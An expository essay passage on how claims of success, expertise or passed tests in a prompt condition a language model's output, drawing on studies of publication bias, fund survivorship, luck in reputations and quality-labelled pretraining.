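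The result is still consistent with Russo's guarantee, because the conditioned policy wins two games in three and the random players won three in eight. Douglas and colleagues also found an improvement when they trained a small Decision Transformer on all 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses and tested it against an opponent that moved at random. A win counted as 1 and a draw as 0.5, and conditioning on victory raised the model's average score from 0.57 to 0.71 when it moved first, and from 0.33 to 0.62 when it moved second. Retraining it on its own games raised the scores further.

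A prompt that made the model predict a skilled player's moves might avoid the excessive caution, because skilled players open with a diamond, knowing how to finish. Douglas and colleagues expect the problem to persist in tasks where nothing in the prompt can distinguish competent people from the rest.

A model asked for success can also fall short because its training text mixes people with different aims. Imagine a collection of recipes in which half the cooks want a crisp crust and half want a soft one. A hot oven gives a crisp crust 90% of the time and a cool oven 10% of the time, and every cook chooses the right oven for their aim. Across the collection, half the crusts are crisp. A model conditioned on a crisp crust uses the hot oven 90% of the time and gets a crisp crust 82% of the time. That is much better than the collection's 50% but worse than the 90% for the cooks who wanted a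 crisp crust.

Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, analyse this effect as two steps. Pooling everyone's behaviour can make it worse for any particular goal, and conditioning on the outcome then improves the pooled behaviour. In their example, the improvement did not make up for the harm from pooling, so the final policies got about 13% less reward than the policies that had pursued each goal from the start. A prompt for the recipe collection could avoid this loss by stating the aim as well as the result: "She wanted a crisp crust, and she got one."

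### What text does to the guarantee

Russo's guarantee requires exact conditioning, honest labels and complete records. Text breaks all three requirements to some extent.

Language models only approximate the probabilities that exact conditioning would give. Russo proves a limit on the damage when a model imitates successful episodes imperfectly. In language generation, the success rate differs from that of exact conditioning by at most

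√(excess prediction loss ÷ 2)

where the excess loss is the extra error in predicting a whole successful text, measured in natural logarithms. An excess of 0.02 could change the success rate by up to 10 percentage points. The errors add up over a text, however. An excess of only 0.001 per token comes to 1 over 1,000 tokens, and the limit is then about 71 percentage points, which is too loose to be useful.

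Evidence also suggests that language models handle probabilities inconsistently. According to *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), Falck and colleagues found in 2024 that modern models violate a necessary condition for Bayesian updating, which is that the average of a model's possible later predictions should equal its present one. *Latent Coherence* (2026) cites earlier findings that models break simpler rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1. These results make it unlikely that models condition exactly on a prompt, but they don't show whether the errors favour lucky strategies.

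False labels are a more obvious problem, because a prompt can only condition on a claim of success. They do limited harm if failures are equally likely to be reported as successes under every strategy. Suppose one strategy works 60% of the time and another 20%, people use them equally often, and writers describe half of all failures as successes. The better strategy then appears to work 80% of the time and the worse one 60%. Conditioning on claimed success still favours the better strategy, though less strongly than it should, and raises the true success rate from 40% to about 43%. With honest labels, it would reach 50%.

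The result can reverse if users of one strategy lie more than users of the other. Suppose only users of the worse strategy lie, and they describe 80% of their failures as successes. Its apparent success rate is then 84%, compared with a true rate of 60% for the better strategy, and conditioning on reported success lowers the true success rate to about 37%. This could plausibly happen with a strategy whose promoters sell courses about it.

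Complete records must include whatever the recorded people knew when they acted. Douglas and colleagues give the example of an expert trader who can tell whether a share is about to rise or fall, and who buys or sells accordingly. If the records show only the trades, buying always made a profit and so did selling. A model trained on these records buys half the time and sells the other half. It predicts a profit either way but makes one only half the time, while the expert never lost. This breaks the guarantee, because the model does worse than the behaviour in its training data.

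The researchers produced a similar failure in an experiment with a padlock that had 15 switches. The recorded players knew the whole code and always opened the lock. Part of the code changed from game to game, and the model couldn't see that part. It had learned to expect success after the last switches moved, but it found the right code only about 16% of the time. Written advice often also omits information that the person acted on. An investor's memoir, for example, may list every purchase but leave out the conversations that prompted them.

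Complete records must also include the failures, and people may write about one strategy's failures far more often than another's.

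## How selective reporting changes what successful text recommends

Unreported failures, the best-known fault in written records, don't change what the successful accounts contain. If a gambler doesn't report a loss, the number of published wins stays the same, and a model conditioned on success draws only on the wins. Its recommendations go wrong if people write about a larger share of one strategy's wins than of another's. Unreported losses do matter for judging whether the user would have done better without claiming success in the prompt.

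### Counting the accounts

Four numbers describe how a strategy ends up in writing:

- f is the share of people who try it.
- p is its true success rate.
- w is the average number of written accounts of each win.
- l is the average number of written accounts of each loss.

Most wins and losses leave no written trace, so w and l are usually well below 1. A win that many people retell can push w above 1.

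Each strategy then produces accounts in these proportions:

accounts of success: f × p × w  
accounts of failure: f × (1 − p) × l

A model that conditions exactly on success recommends each strategy in proportion to its reported successes, so the share of failures that get reported, l, has no effect. If the share of successes that get reported, w, is the same for every strategy, it cancels out, and the model makes the same recommendations it would make from complete records, even if success stories outnumber accounts of failure by a hundred to one.

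A prompt that leaves out the result, such as "Here is what she did with her savings", draws on accounts of success and failure together. As with complete records, a claim of success then weights each strategy by its success rate, except that the rate is now the reported one, which is the share of a strategy's written accounts that describe success:

reported success rate = pw ÷ (pw + (1 − p)l)

Unreported losses change a strategy's reported success rate. With two strategies, a prompt that claims success helps if the better strategy has the higher reported rate, and does harm if the worse one does.

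### A steady strategy and a gamble

In this invented example, a steady strategy works 60% of the time and a gamble works 10%. Equal numbers of people try each, so 35% succeed overall. The table shows what a model would recommend if it matched the written accounts exactly, and how often people who followed its recommendations would succeed.

| What people write about | Gamble's share, result omitted | Gamble's share, success claimed | True success rate, result omitted | True success rate, success claimed |
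|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every win and loss, once each | 50% | 14.3% | 35% | 52.9% |
| Wins only | 14.3% | 14.3% | 52.9% | 52.9% |
| Everything except 95% of the gamble's losses | 12.7% | 14.3% | 53.7% | 52.9% |
| Everything, with ten accounts of each gambling win | 65.5% | 62.5% | 27.2% | 28.8% |

If people write only about wins, the words "and it worked" exclude nothing, because the writers have already left out the failures. In this case, training on accounts of only successes leads to better choices than training on complete records would without a claim of success.

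Claiming success in a prompt becomes harmful when people underreport only the gamble's losses. Suppose 1,000 people try each strategy. The gamble leaves 100 accounts of wins and 45 of losses, so its reported success rate is 69%, while the steady strategy's is an accurate 60%. Claiming success therefore moves the model towards the gamble. The harm is small because underreporting losses also makes the gamble rarer in text. When the prompt omits the result, the gamble makes up 12.7% of the accounts, instead of the half it would make up if every loss were reported.

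Russo's guarantee still holds for the written accounts, where claiming success raises the reported success rate from 61.1% to 61.3%. Anyone who judged the prompt by these accounts would conclude that it had helped slightly, even though the true success rate fell.

If each gambling win produces ten accounts, the damage is much greater. There are now 1,000 accounts of the gamble succeeding and 900 of it failing, against 600 and 400 for the steady strategy. A model conditioned on success recommends the gamble 62.5% of the time, and people who follow its recommendations succeed less often than people who choose a strategy by tossing a coin. Removing the claim of success from the prompt would make things slightly worse, because most accounts of failure are about the gamble too.

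The argument about prompts assumed that a gamble is more likely to be written about when it pays off than when it fails. This is true both when gamblers hide their losses and when other people retell their wins. A model conditioned on success makes recommendations based on how the gamble's reported wins compare with the steady strategy's, so hiding losses barely affects the recommendation, but retelling wins ruins it.

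### How strong the bias must be

A calculation with odds shows when claiming success does harm. The odds of success are the number of wins for each loss, and selective reporting multiplies them by a simple factor:

reported odds = true odds × (w ÷ l)

The true odds of success are 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5 for the steady strategy and 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.11, for the gamble, so the steady strategy's odds are 13.5 times as high. Claiming success therefore favours the gamble only if w ÷ l is more than 13.5 times as large for the gamble as for the steady strategy. It is 20 times as large when gamblers hide 95% of their losses, but only 10 times as large, which is below this threshold, when other people write ten accounts of each gambling win.

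The two biases do the most harm together, and this is when prompting for success clearly makes choices worse. If gamblers hide 95% of their losses and each win gets ten accounts, a model recommends the gamble 51% of the time when the prompt omits the result and 62.5% when it claims success. The true success rate falls from about 34% to 29%.

Much weaker bias can reverse the order of two strategies with similar success rates. If one works 55% of the time and the other 50%, a difference of about a fifth in w ÷ l is enough. Choosing the worse strategy then lowers the chance of success by at most five percentage points, although the financial loss could be far larger if that strategy's failures are ruinous.

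Comparing reported success rates can lead to worse recommendations than conditioning on success. Suppose a user asks which strategy works more often, and the model picks the one with the higher reported rate. With 95% of the gamble's losses hidden, it would recommend the gamble every time, and its users would succeed 10% of the time. Conditioning on success would raise that to 52.9%. Like ESPER's averages, the comparison depends on accounts of failure. It does better when wins are over-reported instead. If each gambling win is reported ten times, the gamble's reported success rate is only 53%, so the comparison correctly favours the steady strategy.

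### Studies that researchers never wrote up

Measuring w and l directly requires a list of every attempt, including those that left no text. In *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014) used the archive of TESS, a programme that runs survey experiments for American social scientists, as such a list. Researchers compete for places, so the archive records each experiment whether or not anyone publishes it. Franco and colleagues traced 221 experiments from 2002 to 2012 by searching for papers and writing to the researchers.

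They called a result strong if the data supported all or most of the researchers' hypotheses, null if the data supported few or none, and mixed otherwise. The strong and null results ended up as follows.

| | Strong results | Null results |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 91 | 48 |
| Researchers wrote a paper | 96% | 35% |
| A journal published it | 62% | 21% |

If a strong result counts as a win and a null result as a loss, w is 0.62, l is 0.21, and w ÷ l is about 3. Strong results outnumber null results by about two to one in the archive and by nearly six to one in the journals.

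Most of the bias came from researchers' choices about which results to write up. Once they had written a paper, its chance of publication was not significantly related to the strength of its results. Franco and colleagues also studied 26 detailed replies from researchers who had found null results and not written them up. Fifteen had given up because they thought a null result could not be published, and nine had turned to other projects. The other two had published papers that supported their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples. A model conditioned on a confirmed hypothesis would draw on those two papers, and its training text would not include the larger experiments that contradicted them.

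A threefold bias can't favour risky strategies if it applies equally to every strategy. Franco and colleagues found no sign that it varied with the lead author's discipline, the researchers' publication record or the year of the experiment, although they could easily have missed moderate differences in a sample of 221. They did not compare bold hypotheses with safe ones. They expect the bias to be at least as strong elsewhere in social science, because TESS experiments are well designed and take effort to obtain, which gives researchers more reason to publish whatever they find.

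When no one has a list of all the attempts, researchers can look for publications whose results could not have affected the decision to publish. Registered reports meet this condition because a journal reviews them and accepts them in principle before the results exist. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary psychology papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

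In odds, that is 24 supported hypotheses for each unsupported one, compared with about 0.8. If selective publication explained the whole difference, w ÷ l would be about 30, ten times the figure from TESS. But Scheel and colleagues suggest that ordinary papers may also contain more false positives. Researchers can try several analyses and report the one that works, so a failure is written up as a success. The two samples also differed in topic and journal.

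The gap is smaller when the papers are matched more closely. *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* (O'Mahony, 2023) paired each of 170 registered reports with two ordinary papers from the same journal and period, matched as closely as possible on topic and design. It counted every hypothesis instead of only the first. On average, the results at least partly supported 46% of the hypotheses in a registered report and 78% of those in an ordinary paper. If selective publication is again the only cause, these figures imply a w ÷ l of about 4, close to the TESS result.

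Such comparisons measure only the ratio of w to l. A journal that prints every success and a quarter of the failures has the same ratio as one that prints 20% of successes and 5% of failures. The ratio is enough to calculate a reported success rate, but a model's recommendations after a claim of success depend on w itself and on how it varies between strategies.

It is also unclear how much of the gap comes from missing papers and how much from flattering analyses. In ordinary preregistration, researchers post their plans before they collect data, but journals can still reject the paper once they know the results. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. On average, 69% of the results were positive in the first group and 68% in the second. One explanation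 is that registered reports have more negative results because journals commit to publishing them. Another is that ordinary preregistration does little to stop researchers from searching for a flattering analysis. The comparison could not settle the matter, partly because researchers who choose to preregister may differ from those who don't.

Citations can increase w further after publication. O'Mahony found that papers with more supported hypotheses received more citations, among both registered reports and ordinary papers. A citation usually repeats the finding in a sentence or two, so a supported hypothesis appears more often in the text as a whole than a count of papers would indicate.

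Luck or error also accounts for a good deal of published success. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (*Nature*, 2026) tested 274 positive claims from 164 papers by repeating the original work, usually with samples large enough to detect an effect of the original size almost every time. The result was statistically significant in the original direction for 55% of the claims. Some of the other effects may have been real but dependent on the original time or place. Even so, a prompt that specifies a statistically significant finding describes a result that many published studies did not produce again when repeated.

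Some fields publish their failures more freely. *The Uptake of Preregistration* examined papers from 19 sports science journals. Of the 1,206 that stated a hypothesis, only 55.5% found support for it. We can't calculate w or l from this figure, since nobody knows how many of the field's hypotheses were correct. But readers of sports science often see unsupported hypotheses, which are rare in the psychology papers that Scheel and colleagues sampled.

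### Funds that disappeared

Selective reporting also affects records of mutual funds, which pool many people's money and invest it. Fund companies tend to close a fund that has done badly or merge it into another, and its record then drops out of many databases. Elton, Gruber and Blake (1996) avoided this problem in *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance* by following every fund that existed at the end of 1976. When a fund merged, they used the terms of the merger to work out what its investors received.

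*Mutual Fund Survivorship* (Carhart, 1997) estimates that leaving out vanished funds inflates annual performance by between zero and two percentage points. It also cites estimates of 0.8 and 1.4 points from other researchers' data. These are biases in average returns, so they don't convert directly into a value of l, but they come from records in which l is close to zero for any fund that closed.

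A later paper, also titled *Mutual Fund Survivorship* (Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues, 2002), covers 2,071 American stock funds from 1962 to 1995, of which 725 had disappeared by the end. The vanished funds had trailed the survivors by about four percentage points a year. Leaving them out inflated average annual performance by only 0.07 points in one-year samples, but by about 1 point in samples longer than 15 years. The bias is larger in long samples because funds usually close after several poor years rather than one, and a long sample of survivors includes only funds that avoided closing throughout.

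Riskier funds disappeared faster. Aggressive growth funds disappeared at 4.5% a year, growth and income funds at 3.3%, and long-term growth funds at 2.9%. If those rates held for 15 years, half of the aggressive growth funds and 36% of the long-term growth funds would be gone. This is the same kind of bias as in the example where only gamblers hid their losses, but it is probably much weaker. Its exact size can't be calculated from closure rates because many poor funds stay open.

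*Mutual-Fund Math Puts A Sheen on Returns* (McDonald, 2004) reported that when a fund merged or closed, the databases that fund companies and the media generally used erased its whole track record, including its good years. This lowers w as well as l for strategies whose followers eventually fail. Text isn't always erased this way. A magazine profile of a star fund manager stays in the archive after the fund has closed, and it remains a success story unless a later article reports the closure.

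Successful investments can vanish from a list too. Ranse (2025), in *Survivorship Bias in Emerging Market Small-Cap Indices*, studied an index of small Indian companies over nine years. Of the 1,437 companies that had been in the index, 82.5% were no longer there. About 16% had left the stock exchange and 33% had shrunk too much to qualify, but another 33% had grown too big. Companies still in the index returned an average of 26.2% a year, compared with 21.2% for all the companies. Ranse reconstructed the old membership lists from trading volumes and prices, so the figures are approximate. This was possible because the exchange's daily price files kept the companies that later disappeared.

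Survivorship can even change the direction of a pattern. *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies* (Brown and colleagues, 1992) showed that it can make past performance seem to predict future performance when it doesn't. A volatile fund that survives two years of selection has probably done well in both, which looks like lasting skill. But Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues found that leaving out closed funds weakened the link between past and future performance. If funds close only after poor combined results over several years, a fund that survives a bad year has probably had a good year to offset it. The effect of missing failures therefore depends on the rule that removed them, which is unknown for most kinds of writing.

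### Books about successful companies

Business writing is closer to the text in a typical success prompt than fund databases are. In *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, Denrell (2003) argues that it underrepresents failure for two reasons: companies that fail cease to exist, so observers can't study them, and books and the business press concentrate on the successful companies that remain. The first lowers l, and the second raises w for companies that do well. Denrell shows in theory that a risky practice with no effect on average performance can appear to improve performance among the survivors, but doesn't measure w or l.

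Suppose that 1,000 cautious companies each earn a 5% profit. Of 1,000 bold companies, half earn 20%, and the other half lose 10% and close. Both groups average 5%, but the bold companies still open average 20%. A reader who compares only the surviving companies will conclude that bold companies are more profitable.

A language model would not necessarily make the same mistake. Twice as many cautious companies as risky ones survive, so a model conditioned on "the company is still in business" recommends caution two times in three. Denrell's argument applies most directly to prompts for exceptional success, like the earlier one about making a fortune, and to models that compare the average results of the companies in their training text.

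Writers may also describe the same decision differently once they know how it turned out. Krakovsky (2004), in an article for Stanford's business school, quotes Denrell's observation that people treat a good outcome as a sign of "visionary management" and a bad one as a sign of recklessness. The same gamble can therefore look like two different strategies in text, depending on its outcome. A model may learn that visionary decisions tend to succeed, which is true only because writers seldom call a failed decision visionary. Because the word implies success, a request for a visionary plan is an outcome-conditioned prompt even if it doesn't mention a result.

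Krakovsky writes that Denrell got the idea at a seminar on people who had founded several companies. The speaker praised their persistence and their ability to win support from sceptics. Denrell reflected that someone would need the same qualities "in order to fail spectacularly", since a bad project loses the most money when its founder persists with it and persuades other people to pay for it. Accounts of such failures would show that persistence makes results more variable, but they are the least likely to appear in a book of business advice.

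Neither Denrell's work nor the research on journals and funds measures how often people write about wins from risky strategies compared with wins from safe ones, though the table shows that this ratio has the largest effect on what a model recommends after a claim of success. Risky wins probably get more attention in business, where an unexpected fortune makes a better book than thirty years of modest profits. A tenfold difference is only a guess, and the real difference could be larger for famous companies and close to zero for everyday advice about cooking or plumbing.

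### Where people mostly write about failure

Some writing favours failure over success. Programmers file bug reports when software breaks, but rarely when it runs normally. Air accident investigators publish long accounts of crashes, while routine landings get little more than a log entry. In this kind of writing l is larger than w, so reported success rates are lower than the true ones.

Claiming success in the prompt is most useful when the training text overreports failure. Suppose people write about every loss but only one win in twenty, whichever strategy they used. If 1,000 people try each of the two strategies in the table, the gamble produces 5 accounts of wins and 900 of losses, and the steady strategy produces 30 and 400. If the prompt doesn't mention the result, a model recommends the gamble 68% of the time, because its many losses are all reported. If the prompt claims success,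 the gamble's share falls to 14.3%, and the true success rate of the recommendations rises from 26% to 53%. Repair forums may be like this, since their users describe many failed repairs before anyone posts one that worked.

Airlines and regulators count all flights, not only crashes, so researchers can calculate how often a type of aircraft crashes even though nobody described the safe flights. Few writers of business or financial advice have a comparable count of everyone who tried their method.

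News covers bankruptcies, lost elections and collapsed bridges at length, but it misses many quieter failures. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (Kong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that coverage of companies follows their activity and investors' attention, so companies that fail or quietly leave the market get less of it. A famous bank's collapse may get weeks of coverage, while a small manufacturer closes without a single article. If risky strategies tend to fail dramatically and safe ones quietly, news could report a larger share of the risky strategies' failures, which would lower their reported success rate relative to that of the safe ones.

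Kong and colleagues suggest that training text may likewise over-represent large companies that have survived, though they don't measure this. Of the 164 conference papers on language models in finance that they reviewed, only 1.2% discussed survivorship bias. Tests of whether models absorb such a bias from their training text come later.

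## What claims of expertise, success and passed tests each tell a model

"This worked", "the author is an expert" and "this code passes its tests" leave very different amounts of room for luck, though users often treat them as interchangeable ways to ask for good work. "This worked" describes one result, which may have been due to chance. A claim of expertise describes a person, who may have earned the title over many attempts. A claim of passed tests refers to a check on the text itself, which anyone with the same tests can usually repeat.

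### One result or a long record

A single success is weak evidence about a strategy, but repeated successes are much stronger evidence. In the previous section's example, a steady strategy worked 60% of the time and a gamble 10%, so with complete records one success made the steady strategy six times as likely as the gamble. If someone succeeds three times with the same strategy, and luck is independent each time, the ratio rises to 6 × 6 × 6, or 216.

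Most experts have seen the results of many of their own attempts. A claim of expertise can therefore work rather like ESPER's averages, which replace the return of one episode with the average return of many similar ones. Experts may also know how other people's attempts turned out. A doctor who has never seen a drug fail may still have read reports of trials that include the failures.

The benefit depends on how the prompt describes the record. Suppose in the game of banking or gambling, 10,000 people always bank and another 10,000 always gamble for the 1% chance of 10 points.

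| Description of the player | Bankers who fit it | Gamblers expected to fit it |
|---|---|---|
| Scored 10 in a single game | 0 | 100 |
| Averaged at least 1 point over 10 games | 10,000 | 956 |
| Averaged at least 1 point over 100 games | 10,000 | Fewer than 1 |
| Averaged more than 1 point over 10 games | 0 | 43 |

A language model conditioned on a solid record of ten games would bank 91% of the time, and almost always with a record of 100 games. But if the prompt describes someone who outscored every banker, only lucky gamblers fit. Liu and Tsay describe a 1991 model by the organisation theorist James March in which the same thing happens with companies. When enough of them compete, the top performer is likely to be the one with the most variable results, whatever its average. "An experienced investor" is therefore a safer description to use in a prompt than "the most successful investor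 of her generation".

A claim of expertise such as "the analyst who predicted the crash" is based on a single outcome. Jerker Denrell, who studied forecasters with Christina Fang, explains in the research summary *top performance and strategic opportunities* that a correct forecast of an extreme event can be a sign of poor foresight. Forecasters who often make bold predictions are more likely to get one of these events right, and they tend to be people who overreact to weak signals.

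### Reputations built on luck

Denrell and Chengwei Liu showed in 2012 that the most successful people need not be the most able on average, even when skill helps everyone who has it. Their paper, *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, simulates players who succeed or fail in repeated rounds. The players differ in skill, and middling levels are the most common, as Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains. Success in one round makes success in later rounds more likely, and failure makes it less likely.

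The health site The Doctor Will See You Now reports that the simulation had five million players and 50 rounds, and that players differed in how strongly one round affected the next. The most skilled players averaged about 40 successes, and those who succeeded in all 50 rounds were less skilled.

A simpler version shows why. Suppose one player in ten is strong and wins 80% of the time, while the rest win 50% of the time. Half of all players work in trades where each round is independent of the others. The other half work in trades where the first result repeats for all 50 rounds.

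In a fresh-start trade, even a strong player has about one chance in 70,000 of winning every round. Almost every perfect record therefore comes from a trade where one result decided every round, and only 15% of players with perfect records are strong. A record of 40 wins can only come from a fresh-start trade, and 99.9% of players with that record are strong.

Denrell and Liu also tried a model with random noise in place of this reinforcement. According to Oikofuge, they got similar results when the noise was large.

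Denrell and Liu describe the limits of this argument in a later paper, *When Reinforcing Processes Generate an Outcome-Quality Dip*. Their 2012 model assumes that observers don't know how strong the reinforcement is, so an extreme result is evidence that it was strong. If observers already know its strength, an extreme result adds no evidence about it. In the trades where the first result repeats, 15% of those with perfect records are strong players, compared with 4% of those who never won, so success is again a sign of skill.

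The later paper also shows that moderate success is not always the better sign. When early popularity attracts more customers, a poor product with a lucky start may reach middling sales and outsell a good product without one. Denrell and Liu found this pattern in action and adventure films, where average audience ratings rose with ticket sales, then fell, then rose again. They did not find it in dramas, which open in fewer cinemas and depend less on early popularity.

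Real reputations show some of these effects, as in the American music charts described earlier. *When Reinforcing Processes Generate an Outcome-Quality Dip* also describes an experiment in which eight separate groups could download the same 48 songs. In one group, a song of medium quality, according to independent ratings, became the most popular after an early lead.

Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) looked for the effect in Swedish men's earnings, using cognitive tests they had taken for military service. Linköping University (2023) reports that average ability levelled off above about €60,000 a year, at one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly worse than the group just below them, although they earned about twice as much as the top 2–3%. The plateau may not be universal, as the blogger persistentruminator, in *IQ & Income*, mentions data from Norway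 and Finland in which ability and earnings remained linked beyond that level. Cognitive tests also miss much of what makes someone good at a job.

A claim of great success is still evidence of ability, but much weaker than it appears. Sweden's top earners were well above average in ability, and in the simplified game 15% of the players with perfect records were strong, compared with 10% of all players.

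Longer selection doesn't always fix this. Liu and Tsay describe an earlier model by March in which each round of promotion removes the least skilled people, until the survivors are so alike that chance decides who rises further. In data on school superintendents in Wisconsin, the chances of promotion or dismissal did not vary from person to person. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens show in *When More Selection is Worse* that the average skill of survivors can rise at first and then fall as selection continues. A prompt that says "expert" may therefore get most of the available benefit, since the difference between a "world-leading expert" and other experts may be mostly luck.

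### A check that anyone can repeat

A software test runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the output with the right answer. If neither the program nor the test involves chance, the result is the same every time, so a pass differs from a lucky gamble. A program with a mistake can still pass by luck if the tests miss it, but the mistake will affect every user whose input triggers it.

Incomplete tests weaken the claim without reversing it. If 30% of the programs that people write for a task are correct, and correct programs always pass, then

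share of passing programs that are correct = 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × share of incorrect programs that pass)

If one in ten incorrect programs passes the tests, 81% of the passing programs are correct. If half of the incorrect programs pass, 46% of the passing programs are correct, which is still higher than the 30% among all programs. Conditioning on a pass does harm only if correct programs fail more often than incorrect ones, which could happen if the tests were written for an older version of the task.

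When a user types "The following code passes all its tests" before the model has written any code, no one has run the tests yet. The sentence may lead the model to write code that resembles tested code, but the user still has to run the tests to find out whether it passes.

### Claims that nobody checked

Advertisers, writers of poor tutorials and people who sell courses also claim success and expertise. The effect of a claim depends on who tends to make it:

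odds of an expert author, given the claim = odds before the claim × P(claim | expert) ÷ P(claim | not an expert)

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 web pages about back pain, physiotherapists wrote 100 and people selling remedies wrote the other 900. Only 5% of the physiotherapists call themselves experts, since their readers already know who they are, but 40% of the sellers do. The pages that claim expertise are therefore 5 by physiotherapists and 360 by sellers, so a model conditioned on the word "expert" would imitate a physiotherapist 1.4% of the time, compared with 10% without it.

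These numbers are invented, and in many fields experts state their credentials more often than other people do. An editor's note introducing the author is also more reliable than the author's boast. But the example shows that a claim of expertise can lead to worse advice even if every real expert gives excellent advice and luck doesn't affect the results. Two paragraphs of competent analysis at the start of a prompt may be better evidence of an expert author than the word "expert", because a salesman would find the analysis harder to write.

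False claims of success have a similar effect. They can favour a bad strategy if its users lie more than other people, as an earlier section showed, but they can also change the kind of text that follows. "This simple trick worked for me!" is typical of testimonials, so a base model is likely to continue it with a testimonial. "I replaced the valve and the leak stopped" also claims success, but it reads more like a post on a repair forum.

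A comment such as "tested and working" may appear above a program that its author never ran. The printed output of a test run is probably better evidence, because few people would bother to invent it. It loses this advantage in a prompt, where a user can type invented output as easily as a comment.

### Skill that depends on hidden knowledge

An honest expert with a long record can still be a bad person to copy. The simplest example in *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) has two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is opens the right box every time. Records that leave out what the expert knew show only that the expert opened both boxes equally often and always found the prize.

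A model trained on these records opens each box half the time. Having opened box 1, it predicts the prize with certainty, because nobody in the records opened box 1 unless the prize was there. The true chance is 50%:

P(prize | the expert opened box 1) = 1  
P(prize | do(open box 1)) = 1/2

The word "do" is standard notation for an action that someone takes regardless of the hidden facts. Unlike the expert's choice of box, the model's choice isn't evidence about where the prize is. Ortega and colleagues conclude that a model should learn from the effects of its own actions but never treat the actions themselves as evidence about the world.

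The expert trader from an earlier section always knew which way a share would move. The expert with the boxes has the same advantage, and a model that copies the trades makes the same mistake. Douglas and colleagues suggest that something similar happens in ordinary text. When the text doesn't identify who wrote a research paper, a language model may guess "Maxwell", then treat its guess as evidence and continue as though Maxwell were the author.

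This failure is easy to mistake for one caused by luck. Complete records would distinguish an informed trader, whose trades all made money, from one who guessed and lost money on half of them. If people publish only the profitable trades, the two traders leave identical accounts. A model can't repeat either trader's success by copying the trades, but a user can sometimes help it repeat the informed trader's by supplying the missing knowledge.

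Copying an informed expert can even be worse than making an uninformed guess. Say that 60% of overheating cars have a faulty thermostat and 40% have a faulty water pump, and that mechanics who inspect the car always identify the fault. A model that sees only the words "the car overheats" names the thermostat 60% of the time and the pump 40% of the time, so it is right in

(0.6 × 0.6) + (0.4 × 0.4) = 52%

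of cases. Always naming the thermostat would be right in 60%. "An expert mechanic diagnosed the car" doesn't help here, because the mechanic's advantage came from looking at the engine.

A claim of success can also mislead the model about the user's situation. Ortega and colleagues point out that choosing a goal and conditioning on reaching it gives no evidence about the hidden facts, yet the model updates as if it did. In a hypothetical example, half of the patients with some symptom have a mild illness, and 95% of them recover with rest. The other half have a severe illness, and 40% of them recover after surgery. About 70% of those who recover therefore had the mild illness. Writing "The patient recovered fully after" in the prompt pushes the model towards recommending rest, although the user's illness is no more likely to be mild than before. A claim of expertise could cause the opposite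 error, since specialists tend to see the most serious cases.

The problem shrinks when the model has access to what the expert saw. Ortega and colleagues note that in some tasks the observations are rich enough to identify the hidden facts. A user can supply more of this information by describing the engine noise or pasting in the blood test results. Code often requires less added detail, because the program and the task may both be on the page. Even so, a program that passed its tests on the author's computer may rely on a settings file or library version not shown on the page.

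Training a model on the results of its own actions reduces its false confidence but doesn't supply the facts it lacks. In the earlier padlock experiment, Douglas and colleagues retrained the model on its own attempts, which they labelled as failures when the lock stayed shut. Their measure of the gap between the model's expectation of success and the truth fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The share of locks it opened barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, because it still couldn't see the changing part of the code. The experts' examples had still been useful, since a model trained only on random play opened fewer than one lock in a thousand.

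The table compares the three claims on each of these points.

| | "This worked" | "The author is an expert" | "This code passes its tests" |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the prompt asserts | One attempt succeeded | A person has skill, often shown over many attempts | A program gave the right output on chosen inputs |
| How much luck it can carry | A lot, if chance affects the result | Little after a long, solid record, but much more for top performers and one-off triumphs | Little from the environment if the check is repeatable, though the tests may miss mistakes |
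| How it can be false | The writer invents or exaggerates the result | The writer is selling something, or earned the title by luck | Nobody ran the tests, or the tests check the wrong thing |
| What the model may lack | The circumstances that made the attempt work | What the expert saw or knew | The author's software, settings and test inputs |

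## Experiments with success labels and claims of skill

Under premise 1 of the argument about prompts, a claim of quality works as an outcome condition on the text that follows. The effect should be clearest in a model whose developers honestly labeled its training text by quality, because the labels then correlate with quality. Ordinary prompts are a harder case because nobody checked the claims in the training text and users can word their own claims in many ways.

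### Sentences labelled good or bad

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) put such labels on the training text of small language models. They divided documents into sentences and programs into lines, and rated each piece with an automatic scorer. One scorer estimated the probability that a sentence was toxic, meaning rude enough to make people leave a discussion. Another counted personal details such as phone numbers, and a third counted breaches of the style guide for the programming language Python. The researchers put a marker meaning "good" before each piece that scored well enough, and one meaning "bad" before the rest. To generate text, they started the model with the "good" marker. They compare this to the Decision Transformer, which starts with a target score.

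Samples from the model trained with labels had an average toxicity probability of 0.11%, compared with 1.41% for a model trained without them. The two models did about equally well on tests of language understanding, though the labelled model's text was a little less varied.

Programming was an exception. Models with labels for code style solved fewer problems than ordinary models on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python exercises with tests. The labels selected for tidy code, which isn't necessarily correct.

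In theory, conditioning exactly on "good" gives the same text as training only on the good pieces. Similarly, if people write only about wins, a claim of success excludes nothing. Korbak and colleagues also tried training only on good text, by discarding documents that scored poorly. Filtering reduced unwanted text about as well as labels did, and it worked better for code style. However, in the experiments on personal details and code style, filtering damaged general ability the most, which the researchers measured by how closely a model's predictions matched those of a much larger one. A model trained with labels can still learn grammar and facts from the bad text.

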